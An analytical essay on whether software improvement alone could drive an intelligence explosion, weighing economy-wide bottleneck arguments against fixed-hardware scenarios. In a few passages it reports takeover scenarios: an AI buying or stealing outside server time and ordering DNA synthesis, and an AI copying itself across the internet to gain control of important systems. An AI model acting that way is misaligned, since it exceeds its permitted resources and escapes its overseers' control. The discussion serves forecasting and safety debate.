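# Can software alone produce an intelligence explosion?

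## The question and three things it can mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems speed up AI progress so much that years' worth happens in months or less. Computer scientists have discussed the possibility for about sixty years. It has become a practical question because AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's many authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and people from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

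Some people think an intelligence explosion could run on existing computers, because AI systems would keep finding better ways to use them. Others think better software always depends on new chips, energy, data, tools and specialised work, which the whole economy supplies at its own pace.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought it would "unquestionably" follow that human intelligence would soon be far behind.

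He left implicit that the process repeats. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a chain in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its maker at making AI. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement to AI raises the capacity to make the next one. Ord uses the term broadly, to cover both an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system, whether people do nearly all of the work or none of it.

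It also covers chains that fizzle out. Suppose the second AI is 10 per cent better than the first, the third is 5 per cent better than the second, and the gains go on halving. The chain never ends, but the total gain is only about 21 per cent. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this, or steps that come faster and faster. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in it led on average to 1.0006 new ones, which was enough to double the reaction every two minutes. Just below one, the reaction would have levelled off. Yudkowsky adds that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. Recent growth models express the corresponding balance for AI as a single number, the returns to research, or r.

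### How developers make an AI system and improve it

Modern AI systems get their abilities from training rather than from rules written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual method. Developers set up a network of connected nodes and feed it very large amounts of text, images or other data. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections, and the model improves over many rounds. Further stages of training follow, and developers can also let the finished system use more computation on each answer. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

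Developers can therefore improve AI through better algorithms, more or better data, and more compute, which means both computing hardware and the calculations it performs. Laboratories use compute for experiments as well as for training. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the run that produces a named model is only the last step of a long search, in which companies test ideas at various scales, generate artificial data and train models that they never release. At all three companies they studied, the final runs took a small share of the compute used for research and development.

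The remaining job is running copies of the finished model, which engineers call inference. A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Li (2026), in Epoch AI's *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, estimated that the memory on AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents on leading models at the same time. If the copies can do research, the chips that run them supply research labor.

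Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, used press reports to break down OpenAI's 2024 compute spending into $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute (a cost spread over several years).

A hardware gain means more or better chips. Chan and colleagues define software as everything else that makes AI research more productive, including data, algorithms, code and the way a laboratory organises its work. A laboratory can use a better algorithm almost at once, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

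Software efficiency is the amount of AI capability that a given quantity of compute yields. Suppose a laboratory trains a model in January with 1,000 units of compute, and by December its researchers have a better training method that needs only 500 units to produce an equally capable model. Software efficiency has doubled. With the same chips, the laboratory can now train two such models instead of one, or use all 1,000 units to train a single model as capable as one that would have taken 2,000 units under the old method. It could have made the same gain through hardware by keeping the old method and doubling its chips. Software efficiency can also improve for running a model. If each copy needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies.

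Gains of this sort have come quickly, though estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The requirement halves about every seven and a half months at the low end and every two months at the high end. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the training compute. Different firms built the two models, so the gap partly reflects how the firms work, not just progress over time.

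Software and hardware progress are also harder to separate than the example of the 1,000 units suggests. One earlier estimate put a decade of algorithmic gains at 22,000-fold, against 32-fold for hardware under Moore's law, the long trend towards denser and cheaper chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the algorithmic gain depends on the size of the training run. In small runs it could be as little as 20-fold over ten years, less than the gain from hardware. Most of the progress they measured at 2023 scale came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind most current models, whose advantage is much smaller when compute is scarce. Some software progress therefore produced large gains only because hardware was growing too, so past rates may overstate what software could do on a fixed stock of chips.

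### Three meanings of "software alone"

People who argue about whether software alone could produce an explosion may have any of three claims in mind.

One thing the question can mean is whether a single program, cut off from everything else, could rewrite its own code and become cleverer each time. Few detailed scenarios keep the program isolated for long. In what Yudkowsky calls a "hard takeoff", an AI rewrites its own software, but it may also buy or steal time on outside servers, and it later emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that synthesise molecules to order.

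The fixed-hardware claim, a more modest one, is that AI software improves at an accelerating rate while the stock of chips stays the same. The work may involve one program or millions, people may take part, and it may all draw on the electricity grid and other people's published research. This is a software-only explosion, the kind that Chan and colleagues examine. Fixed hardware is a thought experiment, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. Modellers hold the stock of chips constant to see what software would contribute without hardware growth.

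Another possible meaning is self-sufficiency, where AI systems sustain their progress with no supplies from the wider economy. They would get no power from the grid, no replacement chips, no fresh data from people and no money from customers. An AI that ran its own mines, factories and power stations might manage this, but its hardware would then be growing, so a self-sufficient AI need not have fixed hardware.

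A person can reject isolation and self-sufficiency and still accept the fixed-hardware claim. A company with a full data centre might be unable to get more chips for two years. Thousands of AI copies and a few hundred engineers could work there, trading code, reading outside research and running experiments. Customers' payments would cover the electricity bill, and a technician would replace failed parts with spares. This company would be neither isolated nor self-sufficient. If the compute needed for a given capability halved in eight months, and each later halving took three-quarters as long as the one before, four halvings would take just under two years, and the same chips would yield sixteen times what they did at the start. It is an open question whether a real laboratory could sustain that acceleration, but the company's dependence on its suppliers does not rule it out.

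Much of the dispute comes from confusing these claims. A critic correctly observes that no AI system makes its own chips or funds itself, and concludes that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. The observation refutes the claim of self-sufficiency, but the fixed-hardware claim fails only if outside supplies must grow roughly in step with the software, which needs separate evidence. Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake by inferring from measured gains in software efficiency that a lone machine could do without outside help.

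In 2013 Yudkowsky summarised an early argument that any single AI would be insignificant beside an economy of seven billion people, so for some time the world would contribute more to AI research than one AI could by improving itself. He attributed the argument, with some hesitation, to the economist Robin Hanson. It is a strong objection to the idea of one AI improving itself in isolation, but a weaker one if a company runs a huge number of AI researchers at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of AI researchers, if expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's models do.

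Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute the disagreement among experts mainly to weak evidence, since earlier studies relied on flawed data and models. That seems right for the fixed-hardware claim, and better measurements would help there. But measurements would do little to resolve a disagreement between two people who are denying different claims.

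### Complements, substitutes and bottlenecks

How far outside supplies must keep pace with software depends on how easily one input can replace another. If a bakery with one oven hires a second baker, it sells more bread, but by the time it has hired a tenth, most of them are waiting for the oven. Bakers and ovens are complements because a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. The oven has become the bottleneck, the scarce input that limits the whole process. A kneading machine and a baker's hands are substitutes because the bakery can use either to make dough. Economists call the ease of replacing one input with another the elasticity of substitution.

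The bakers might also discover a recipe that bakes in half the time, which would let the old oven turn out twice as much bread. This is like a gain in software efficiency. But the bakers have to test new recipes in the same oven.

AI research depends on researchers, human or artificial, and on compute. If a million AI researchers are already waiting for chips to test their ideas, another million will add little. But if they can learn most of what they need from small tests that use little compute, a fixed stock of chips will hold them back much less. Economists try to describe this difference with a production function for research, a formula that links inputs such as labour and compute to the progress they yield.

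People hold three main positions on these questions. The economy-wide view is that AI progress comes from the whole economy, and that no single program or project can get far ahead of the rest. Proponents of a software-only explosion think that AI systems doing research could make years of software progress in months, using existing chips. Others expect an explosion that involves the physical economy, with AI helping to design and make chips, build factories and supply energy faster.

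## The case that AI progress belongs to the whole economy

Most of the people who hold the economy-wide view set it out between 2008 and 2017, usually in reply to someone who thought a single AI might outgrow the rest of the world within weeks. None of them gives the whole argument in one place, but their separate points fit together like this:

1. Achieving goals takes tools, energy, materials and other people's knowledge as well as thinking.
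2. AI developers depend on all of these. They use chips, electricity, data and methods that countless specialists supply, and nobody understands more than a small part of how to make them.
3. The inputs are complements, so when one of them improves a great deal, the others soon hold it back.
4. The others improve slowly. Some depend on physical work such as mining and construction, some machines are already close to physical limits, and much other progress consists of small improvements that many people make and share.
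5. Cleverer software would not speed up this slower work by very much.

On this view, AI within a single program or project cannot get far ahead of the rest of the economy, and an intelligence explosion would have to be an explosion of the whole economy.

People who find this argument persuasive sometimes compare a program in the economy to a neuron in a brain. The argument's weak point is the claim that a shortage of other inputs would soon stop software progress. If software could become a thousand times more efficient before that happened, there would have been an explosion even though the inputs are complements. The argument therefore depends on which input runs short and how early.

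### Goals take tools as well as thought

Many writers on AI define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, the essayist Magnus Vinding objects to how they use this definition, because the ability to achieve goals is much broader than cognitive ability, which is roughly what an IQ test measures or what a program displays when it plays chess. Achieving goals also depends on machines, fuel and the rest of a society's technology. Vinding points out that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and no more energy would be available than the day before. People might improve their technology sooner, but they would have to start with what they had.

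He thinks people who predict superintelligence switch from one meaning to the other, arguing that a machine could gain a great deal of cognitive ability and then writing as if it had gained every other ability too.

Some of those other abilities have little room to grow. Vinding estimates that most engines, power plants and similar machines already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. A machine at 15 per cent could improve less than sevenfold, which is under three doublings, and one at 40 per cent only two and a half times. Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* gives further examples: electric motors are about 90 per cent efficient, so they can gain at most another ninth, and the best solar panels exceed 40 per cent.

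These limits are a serious problem for the idea of a self-sufficient AI, which would have to run its own power stations and factories, but they matter much less to the fixed-hardware claim. Algorithms have no known ceiling that close. *The Closing Window* cites estimates of software progress as low as threefold a year, and even at that rate the gains would pass sevenfold in under two years. Progress might be slower on a fixed stock of chips, but nobody has shown that it would hit a physical limit like the motor's.

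Vinding also points out that the cognitive work done by computers has grown exponentially for decades, while economic growth has stayed fairly stable and even declined a little. This is a good reason to doubt that smarter AI would quickly make the world rich. But an intelligence explosion is a burst of progress in AI, and AI could advance very quickly while the production of steel and wheat went on much as before. Vinding would reply that only cognitive ability had exploded in that case. That is true, but most people who worry about a software-only explosion are worried about cognitive ability in the first place, because they expect it to lead to power.

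Vinding's best-known illustration is AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind. Given only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, AlphaZero became superhuman at all three in less than 24 hours of practice. Vinding argues that this practice came after many people had spent years on the algorithm and the computer industry had spent decades on the hardware, so he disputes the enthusiasts' account of a machine that went from nothing to mastery in a day. He doubts that even a team of superhumanly fast researchers could have got the hardware ready anywhere close to twice as fast, because someone would still have had to dig up the materials, refine them and ship them. He adds that the leap was smaller than it sounded. In 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the other 72, and one of Stockfish's developers noted that AlphaZero had played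 a year-old version of Stockfish on poorly chosen hardware.

Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. Human players had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, through a vast record of past games and through masters teaching other masters. AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it in three days of playing against itself.

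Both describe the events correctly. AlphaZero depended on the wider economy for its chips and training methods. But DeepMind didn't need the economy to deliver better chips halfway through the day of training, and the fixed-hardware claim is about what can happen after the chips have arrived. The better reason for caution, which Vinding also gives, is that these programs learn by trial and error in settings where feedback is easy to get. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself repeatedly and learn from every result. Testing a new training method, however, usually requires training a model with it, which takes time and compute.

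### Companies that already improve themselves

People have long used their best machines to build better ones. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who argued in 2010 that companies such as Intel and Google are already self-improving superintelligences of a sort, because large teams of people with computers can do things that no unaided person can. Intel's engineers design new chips on computers that contain earlier ones. Faster chips allow more detailed simulations, and design software takes over more of the engineers' work, so each generation of chips helps them design the next.

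None of this led to runaway growth. Google's revenue, staff and number of servers were still rising when Naam wrote, but by smaller percentages than before, and he saw the same pattern at Intel and most other large technology companies. He concluded that positive feedback is powerful but that negative feedback usually slows it down. Vinding adds that even companies this large are small parts of the world economy and depend on it entirely.

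Naam's examples are good evidence against the assumption, often made when people imagine an isolated program rewriting its own code, that self-improvement must lead to an explosion. They are weaker evidence against the fixed-hardware claim. One problem is the measure, since a company that already serves most of its market has to grow more slowly however good its tools are. More importantly, Intel's human workforce did not multiply with its chips. A chip that was twice as fast gave Intel's engineers better computers, but it did not double their number or make them think twice as fast.

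Yudkowsky had made this reply two years before Naam wrote, in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. They published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" means a sudden leap in AI capability. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work on ten-year-old computers. Computing power was doubling about every 18 months at the time. He suggested that a doubling might take 19 months with the old computers and 17 with computers from ten years in the future. He admitted that he was guessing and invited anyone from Intel to correct him.

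He then supposed that the engineers were themselves programs running on Intel's chips. The first doubling takes 18 months. After that the engineers think twice as fast, so they need only nine months for the next doubling, then four and a half, and so on. An endless series of doublings would fit into 36 months. In his notation, *t* is calendar time and *y* is the amount of thinking time that the researchers have lived through. If the speed of computers grows as e^*y*, and the researchers run at that speed, then

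d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*).

The solution goes to infinity at a finite date, *C*. That is physically impossible, and Yudkowsky said the scenario was unrealistic. He wanted to show how much changes when the feedback runs through the workers and not just their tools.

In the same model, a ten-year stall in chip progress oddly lasts ten years of the researchers' thinking time. If they already run 64 times faster than people, the stall ends in less than two months of calendar time.

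From the economy-wide view, he assumed a lot to get this result. In the scenario, robots and sensors speed up along with the researchers, so factories never hold up progress. Hanson complained in the comments that the model was extremely stark and left out what even the simplest growth models include. Those are good objections to a scenario about chips, but software progress on a fixed stock of hardware doesn't need factories to keep up. If AI researchers make their own software more efficient, the same data centre can run more of them, whereas Intel's engineers had no way to increase their own numbers like this.

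### Trade and the sharing of small improvements

J. Storrs Hall, who has written about AI and nanotechnology, argued that an AI would do much better to specialise, sell its services and buy what it needed than to improve itself alone. To become a world power on its own, it would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people with all their natural resources and machinery. An AI that could earn a million dollars a day by writing software would have little reason to smelt its own aluminium. Brian Tomasik reports the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* and calls it one of the more convincing of its kind.

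Tomasik saw two ways an AI might be an exception. It might be so different from people that it found a strategy for world domination nobody had thought of, which he doubted. Or it might copy itself across the internet, which he took more seriously. But he noted that a good way for an AI to spread would be to become a useful product that many people want to install, which is again a form of trade. He thought that even a human-level AI might gain control of important systems this way, without rapid self-improvement.

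Hall's argument is strong against the idea of a self-sufficient AI and weaker against that of an isolated program. It is weak against the fixed-hardware claim, because AI companies already follow his advice. They sell the use of their models and buy chips with the money, so a software explosion inside such a company would involve trade throughout. A specialist also doesn't have to outperform the whole economy to get far ahead in its own field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has replied that a focused effort could outpace the contributions of a much larger world, since most of those seven billion people don't work on AI.

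Yudkowsky gives a small example of the same thing in MIRI's reply to Chollet. Garry Kasparov, then the best chess player in the world, won a single game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributes the result to the slowness of human speech, which makes it hard for thousands of people to pool their abilities. The example is less telling for research, which is less self-contained than chess and can be delayed by suppliers.

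In 2008, Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about where rapid progress would happen. He thought economic growth might well accelerate enormously, but across many firms at once rather than within one project. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool seeking money from an investor. UberTool has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to sell very little and keep its main improvements to itself, using each round of better tools to make the next, until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

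In his view, the closest real example of an UberTool was the team led by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed.

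Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer. Most tools take thousands of small ideas as well as a few brilliant ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. In 2010 he made the same point about cities. Nobody fears that a genius will discover a deep theory of cities and build one so superior that everyone moves there, because a city works when people get a great many details right. Hanson expected minds to be like that too, with many parts that depend on one another in ways nobody fully understands.

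He also listed reasons why the leader in a new technology seldom gets far ahead. Rivals learn from leaks, shared standards make copying easier, and firms that buy from one another share in the winner's gains. He called the belief that a small group can do without these links a dream of autarky, or self-sufficiency.

Yudkowsky answered the Engelbart story by comparing Engelbart to someone who buys a bond that pays too little interest to buy many more bonds. Engelbart's inventions helped his team only slightly with the next invention, so we can't infer from the story what would happen if each improvement helped a great deal. Yudkowsky's answer on autarky has held up less well. He observed that an ordinary computer does its own calculations and rarely sends them to distant specialised machines, but questions typed into a chatbot now usually go to a distant data centre full of specialised chips.

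The history of AI since then partly supports each of them. Tomasik quotes Hanson's recollection that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture, the overall design of a system, make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. But one such choice, the transformer, accounted for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured at 2023 scale, which seems to count against the theory of many small improvements. Yet the Google researchers who designed the transformer published it in 2017, and rival companies were free to use it, so the idea spread much as Hanson would have expected.

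Hanson's case is strong against the idea of a lone program that improves itself in secret. Whether it also works against the fixed-hardware claim depends on whether his large community of builders and users could exist inside one company. Chan and colleagues think a leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of AI researchers. That many researchers could certainly try many small improvements, and as the main users of their own research tools, they would find many of the faults themselves. They could not replace outside customers, who discover other faults at a human pace, but it isn't obvious that research on better algorithms has to wait for customers.

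### What runs short when software speeds up

Vinding asks what would happen if a million times as many agents suddenly began working on better software. He answers that hardware production and energy would soon become the bottlenecks, and everyone would be back to advancing the whole economy. He concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking "can the economy explode?" He grants that economic growth has sped up sharply before and that Hanson, among others, thinks it could do so again, but recent trends in growth and computer hardware make him doubt it.

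Some of Vinding's evidence on hardware is out of date. In his list of reasons not to expect an explosion of growth, he wrote that the rapid rise in the compute used for the largest training runs did not seem to have continued after 2018, and that the losses behind it looked unsustainable. DeepMind alone had lost more than a billion dollars in three years. Epoch AI's figures show that compute was still growing rapidly years later. Companies achieved this growth by buying far more chips, which shows that the economy can supply AI with hardware much faster than Vinding expected, but not that AI can outrun the economy.

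Hardware production and energy, the bottlenecks Vinding chose, would limit an explosion that needed more and more machines. But if the stock of chips stays fixed, no more need to be made, and electricity use stays about the same however good the software becomes. To refute the claim that an explosion could happen on fixed hardware, Vinding would have to show that software stops improving when hardware does.

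Vinding observes that much of the recent progress in machine learning came from decades-old ideas that became practical only once computers were powerful enough to run them. If software progress has depended on better hardware all along, it might stall without it. The transformer supports this argument to some extent, because it gives much less advantage when compute is scarce. But the past is an imperfect test, because hardware and the number of researchers rose together, and nobody has yet multiplied the researchers a thousandfold while holding hardware constant.

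Vinding also considers what else the chips could be used for. He discusses emulations, which are detailed computer copies of human brains, but the point also applies to AI researchers. A chip that runs an AI researcher can't run a simulation or an experiment at the same time. If engineers already put their computers to the best uses they can find, switching some of them to AI researchers might help, but perhaps not by much. This is the most relevant of his arguments to the fixed-hardware claim, because it concerns competition for a fixed supply of chips. Its strength depends on how many chips a useful AI researcher needs. Better software would reduce that number, as well as the computing power some experiments need.

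François Chollet, who created the Keras machine-learning library, made the bottleneck argument in more general terms. His 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, described software as one cog in a bigger process. If one part of a system can improve itself, he argued, the other parts will inevitably become bottlenecks. In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, a clip from a podcast interview, he illustrated this with an imaginary engine that measures its own acceleration and responds by accelerating harder. Air resistance keeps it from reaching infinite speed. If the air is removed, the engine meets another obstacle, and eventually the limit set by the speed of light.

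Chollet's main evidence is science, which he regards as the best available model of a self-improving AI. Scientists produce tools such as computers and the internet, which help them do more science. The number of scientists and their computing power have grown exponentially, but he thinks progress has been only linear. He cites work by the researcher Michael Nielsen, who asked panels of experts to rate the significance of major discoveries from the past century or more. The ratings showed no acceleration in physics, biology or medicine. Chollet blames what he calls exponential friction. The easy discoveries are made first, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, members of larger groups spend more time keeping one another informed, and the remaining experiments need more expensive equipment.

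Chollet calls this an intuition and not a proof, and it has gaps. Whether progress looks linear depends on how it is measured. Suppose AI researchers make one discovery a year and each discovery halves the compute needed for a given capability. A panel might rate all the discoveries as equally significant and conclude that progress was linear, but after ten years software efficiency would have risen about a thousandfold. Chollet also suggests that scientists and their funders adjust their spending to keep progress linear because they expect it to be. If so, the linear trend reflects how much people chose to invest, and we can't use it to predict what would happen if the supply of researchers suddenly rose by a factor of a thousand.

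Chollet's sources of friction would not all affect AI researchers equally. The decades each new scientist spends learning would matter less, because a company can copy a trained model. But expensive experiments would still be a problem for an AI laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. Chollet's argument therefore challenges the fixed-hardware claim more directly than the other arguments for the economy-wide view, because the bottleneck it describes could be inside the laboratory.

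Yudkowsky answers that a bottleneck may slow a process without stopping it. In MIRI's reply, he denies that he or Bostrom ever claimed that a mind could solve problems independently of its environment. He accepts that some outside experience is necessary, but it doesn't follow that a large amount is. He also points out that people look for ways around a shortage. The world economy kept growing exponentially after 1200 instead of halting for lack of wheat, so every necessary input either kept up or people found a substitute for it.

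Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who could think a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. They would have to use smaller experiments that finished sooner. He guesses that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, so the bottleneck would eliminate 95 per cent of the possible gain. For comparison, he guesses that computers a thousand times faster would speed up today's human researchers at most fivefold.

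These are guesses, and a reader could as easily guess three where he guesses fifty. But they make the disagreement with Chollet much clearer. Even if Chollet is right that speeding up one part of the system creates a bottleneck elsewhere, progress at fifty times the normal pace would still be an explosion, with a year's progress taking about a week. Progress at three times the normal pace would not be much of one. The disagreement is therefore about how large the speedup would be, which general arguments about systems and their parts can't settle.

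Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the shortage of compute for experiments and the months it can take to train each new model as major obstacles. It concludes that both would slow progress but that researchers could plausibly find ways around them. In that case, it argues, systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

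### Many small steps

Tomasik leaned towards Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden takeoff until 2014, when a friend pointed out how severely computing power limits human-level minds. He came to expect a "soft takeoff", in which many parts of society change together as AI gradually improves, though he did not rule out a faster one. He argued that nearly all past innovations in AI had been tiny steps, and that even human evolution was gradual, since no child was ever vastly more intelligent than its parents. In his own experience of machine learning, data mattered more than clever algorithms. He thought AI would advance in small steps even if a government took over the research and kept it secret.

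Tomasik also mentions AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent, which is useless in practice because it would need an astronomical amount of computation. He takes this as a sign that even a perfect algorithm needs either a great deal of hardware or clever approximations, and hence that progress will be slow. But AIXI can also support the opposite conclusion, because if the hard part of intelligence is doing a lot with limited computation, software research that finds better approximations might make AI more capable on existing chips.

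The case for a gradual transition starts from the fact that people already improve AI with a good deal of help from AI. Having AI systems do the work themselves might therefore change little at first, because a laboratory could hand it over bit by bit.

AI eventually changes the supply of researchers. When people improve an AI system, their own abilities stay much the same, and a new generation of experts takes decades to raise and train. When AI systems do the research, a better system can also be a better researcher, and its developer can make more copies as soon as the compute is available. Yudkowsky thought this made a program that improves its own way of thinking fundamentally different from earlier inventions such as farming or science, which left the human brain unchanged.

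Small steps do not prevent this. If each improvement makes software 5 per cent more efficient, a hundred of them multiply its efficiency by about 130. That takes more than eight years at one improvement a month, but only a little over three months at one a day. Tomasik's argument therefore works well against the scenario of a lone program becoming superintelligent through one brilliant insight, but less well against that of many automated researchers making ordinary improvements very quickly. He expected that even in a soft takeoff, people would eventually be unable to keep up with the speed of AI thinking and would have to hand control to trusted AI systems or to faster, digital versions of themselves.

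## Is a program to the economy what a neuron is to a brain?

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and none of them can do arithmetic or hold a conversation alone. Abilities such as speech come from the network of neurons exchanging signals. People who hold the economy-wide view sometimes argue that a program is to the economy what a neuron is to the brain, and that expecting one program to become superintelligent by itself is like expecting one neuron to become smarter than the brain it belongs to.

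Vinding makes a similar comparison about repair. Human bodies mend themselves, partly with thrombocytes, the blood cells that help wounds to clot. He writes that a computer's thrombocytes are all outside it, in specialised tools and people spread across the economy. He thinks it very unlikely that one powerful machine could ever overtake all of these tools and people.

The comparison pairs things up like this:

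| In the brain | In the economy | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron | A program | Each is a small, specialised part |
| The brain | The economy | The whole can do far more than any part |
| Signals between neurons | Trade, data and published research | Each part uses what the others send |
| Blood supply | Chips and electricity | Each part stops without it |

The comparison between the economy and a brain has some basis. Tomasik calls the world economy a literal superintelligence because it is more intelligent than any one person and keeps improving itself.

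Written out, the argument is:

1. A neuron can do nothing useful without signals from other neurons and blood from the body.
2. So a neuron can't get far ahead of its brain.
3. A program depends on the economy as a neuron depends on its brain.
4. So a program can't get far ahead of the economy.

The weak point is the inference from step 1 to step 2. A neuron does depend on its surroundings, but other things also keep it small. A mature neuron hardly ever divides, it can't redesign itself or copy what it has learned to another neuron, and the skull leaves it no room to grow. These limits would hold even if it needed no signals from its neighbours. If a program doesn't share these limits, the argument rests entirely on the program's dependence on the economy.

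### Depending on the economy without keeping to its pace

Vinding repeats the old observation that nobody knows how to make a pencil, because the wood, the graphite and the machinery all come from different specialists. He argues that even the best programmers likewise know only a tiny part of how to make better machines. He is right about that, but a novelist who can't make a pencil can still write a second novel that is much better than her first, as long as she can keep getting the same kind of pencil.

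An AI laboratory also has needs that stay much the same as its software improves. It has to replace failed chips, for example, but the number that fail each month depends on how many are running and how heavily they are used, not on how capable the software is. Other needs, such as compute for testing new ideas, may grow with every improvement. Only needs that grow in this way can tie the pace of software progress to the pace of the economy, and the comparison with a neuron doesn't distinguish them from needs that stay the same.

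Parts of the economy have often developed at very different speeds. Tomasik compares Chollet's point about bottlenecks with Liebig's law, a rule from farming that the scarcest nutrient limits a plant's growth. He adds that single sectors can still grow rapidly while the whole economy is held back. Chipmaking is an example. For decades chipmakers depended on the rest of the economy for everything from purified silicon to their customers' wages, and they needed more and more engineers and increasingly expensive factories. Even so, their products improved many times faster than the average product.

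### Copying

Vinding's critique was a reply to an essay by Lukas Gloor, who listed several advantages that software has over brains. One is that people can edit a program, try out different versions and copy the best one hundreds of times, while a brain is much messier to study or change. Vinding answered that people already exploit this advantage of computers, so he saw no reason to expect more radical change than in past decades.

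His reply works for ordinary software. People have long copied spreadsheets and chess programs without setting off an intelligence explosion. But none of those programs could do a researcher's job, and even a thousand copies of a spreadsheet need people to decide what to calculate. Copying a program that can do research a thousand times would add a thousand researchers. We can therefore infer little from past copying about what would happen once the program can improve software without much help.

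Tomasik, who expects a gradual transition, thinks that an AI's speed and ability to copy itself are perhaps the strongest arguments for a fast one. If an AI with human abilities could think 10,000 times faster than a person, it might be worth 10,000 engineers. He expected the world to have far more than 10,000 AI developers by then, so a single fast AI would not outweigh them. But with enough hardware, it could make enough copies of itself to outweigh them.

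He also gives reasons to expect less. Projects get diminishing returns from extra workers, and some tasks can't be divided. Hanson has argued that faster minds would raise economic output once without making it grow faster afterwards. A rival with enough money could also run as many copies. Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, agrees with Hanson that fast growth is much more likely to be spread across many systems than concentrated in one or a few.

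Rival copies are a reason to doubt that one program will get far ahead of all the others, but they don't slow software progress, which could be explosive in five companies at once. The shortage of hardware matters more. Unlike a neuron, which can't divide, a program can be copied, but on a fixed stock of chips the number of running copies can grow only as far as better software reduces the computing power each copy needs.

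### How soon a small part could overtake the rest

A small part that grows quickly doesn't stay small for long, which weakens the comparison between a program and a neuron. The comparison is persuasive in large part because one neuron among 86 billion seems too small to matter, and so does one program in the world economy.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and one part of it produces 1 of them. The part's output doubles every year while everyone else's grows by 3 per cent. After seven years the part produces 128 units and the rest about 122. If *s* is the part's starting share, *g* its yearly growth rate and *h* the growth rate of the rest, the number of years it takes to draw level is

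*T* = ln[(1 − *s*)/*s*] / ln[(1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)].

With *s* = 0.01, *g* = 1 and *h* = 0.03, *T* is 6.9 years. A part that started with one 86-billionth of the total, which is one neuron's share of the neurons in a brain, would need about 38 years. Growth rates matter far more than the starting share. If the part that starts at 1 per cent grew by 20 per cent a year instead of doubling, it would take 30 years to equal the rest, and if it grew by 3 per cent a year it never would.

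This calculation assumes the part can always get the supplies it needs. Suppose each unit it produces uses half a unit of supplies from the rest of the economy. At first it needs only half a unit a year, but by the seventh year it would need 64 units, more than half of everything the rest of the economy makes. If the rest of the economy can spare only a tenth of its output, the part reaches that limit after about four and a half years, when it makes up a sixth of total output. From then on it can grow only as fast as its suppliers, so it never overtakes them.

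Suppose that the part also needs half as many supplies per unit each year. Its output doubles while its total needs stay at half a unit, so the ceiling never limits it. It could overtake the rest with much less improvement. When the two sides are equal, the part can use at most a tenth of a unit of supplies for each unit it makes, down from half a unit at the start. Its needs per unit must therefore fall fivefold in about seven years, or by roughly 21 per cent a year.

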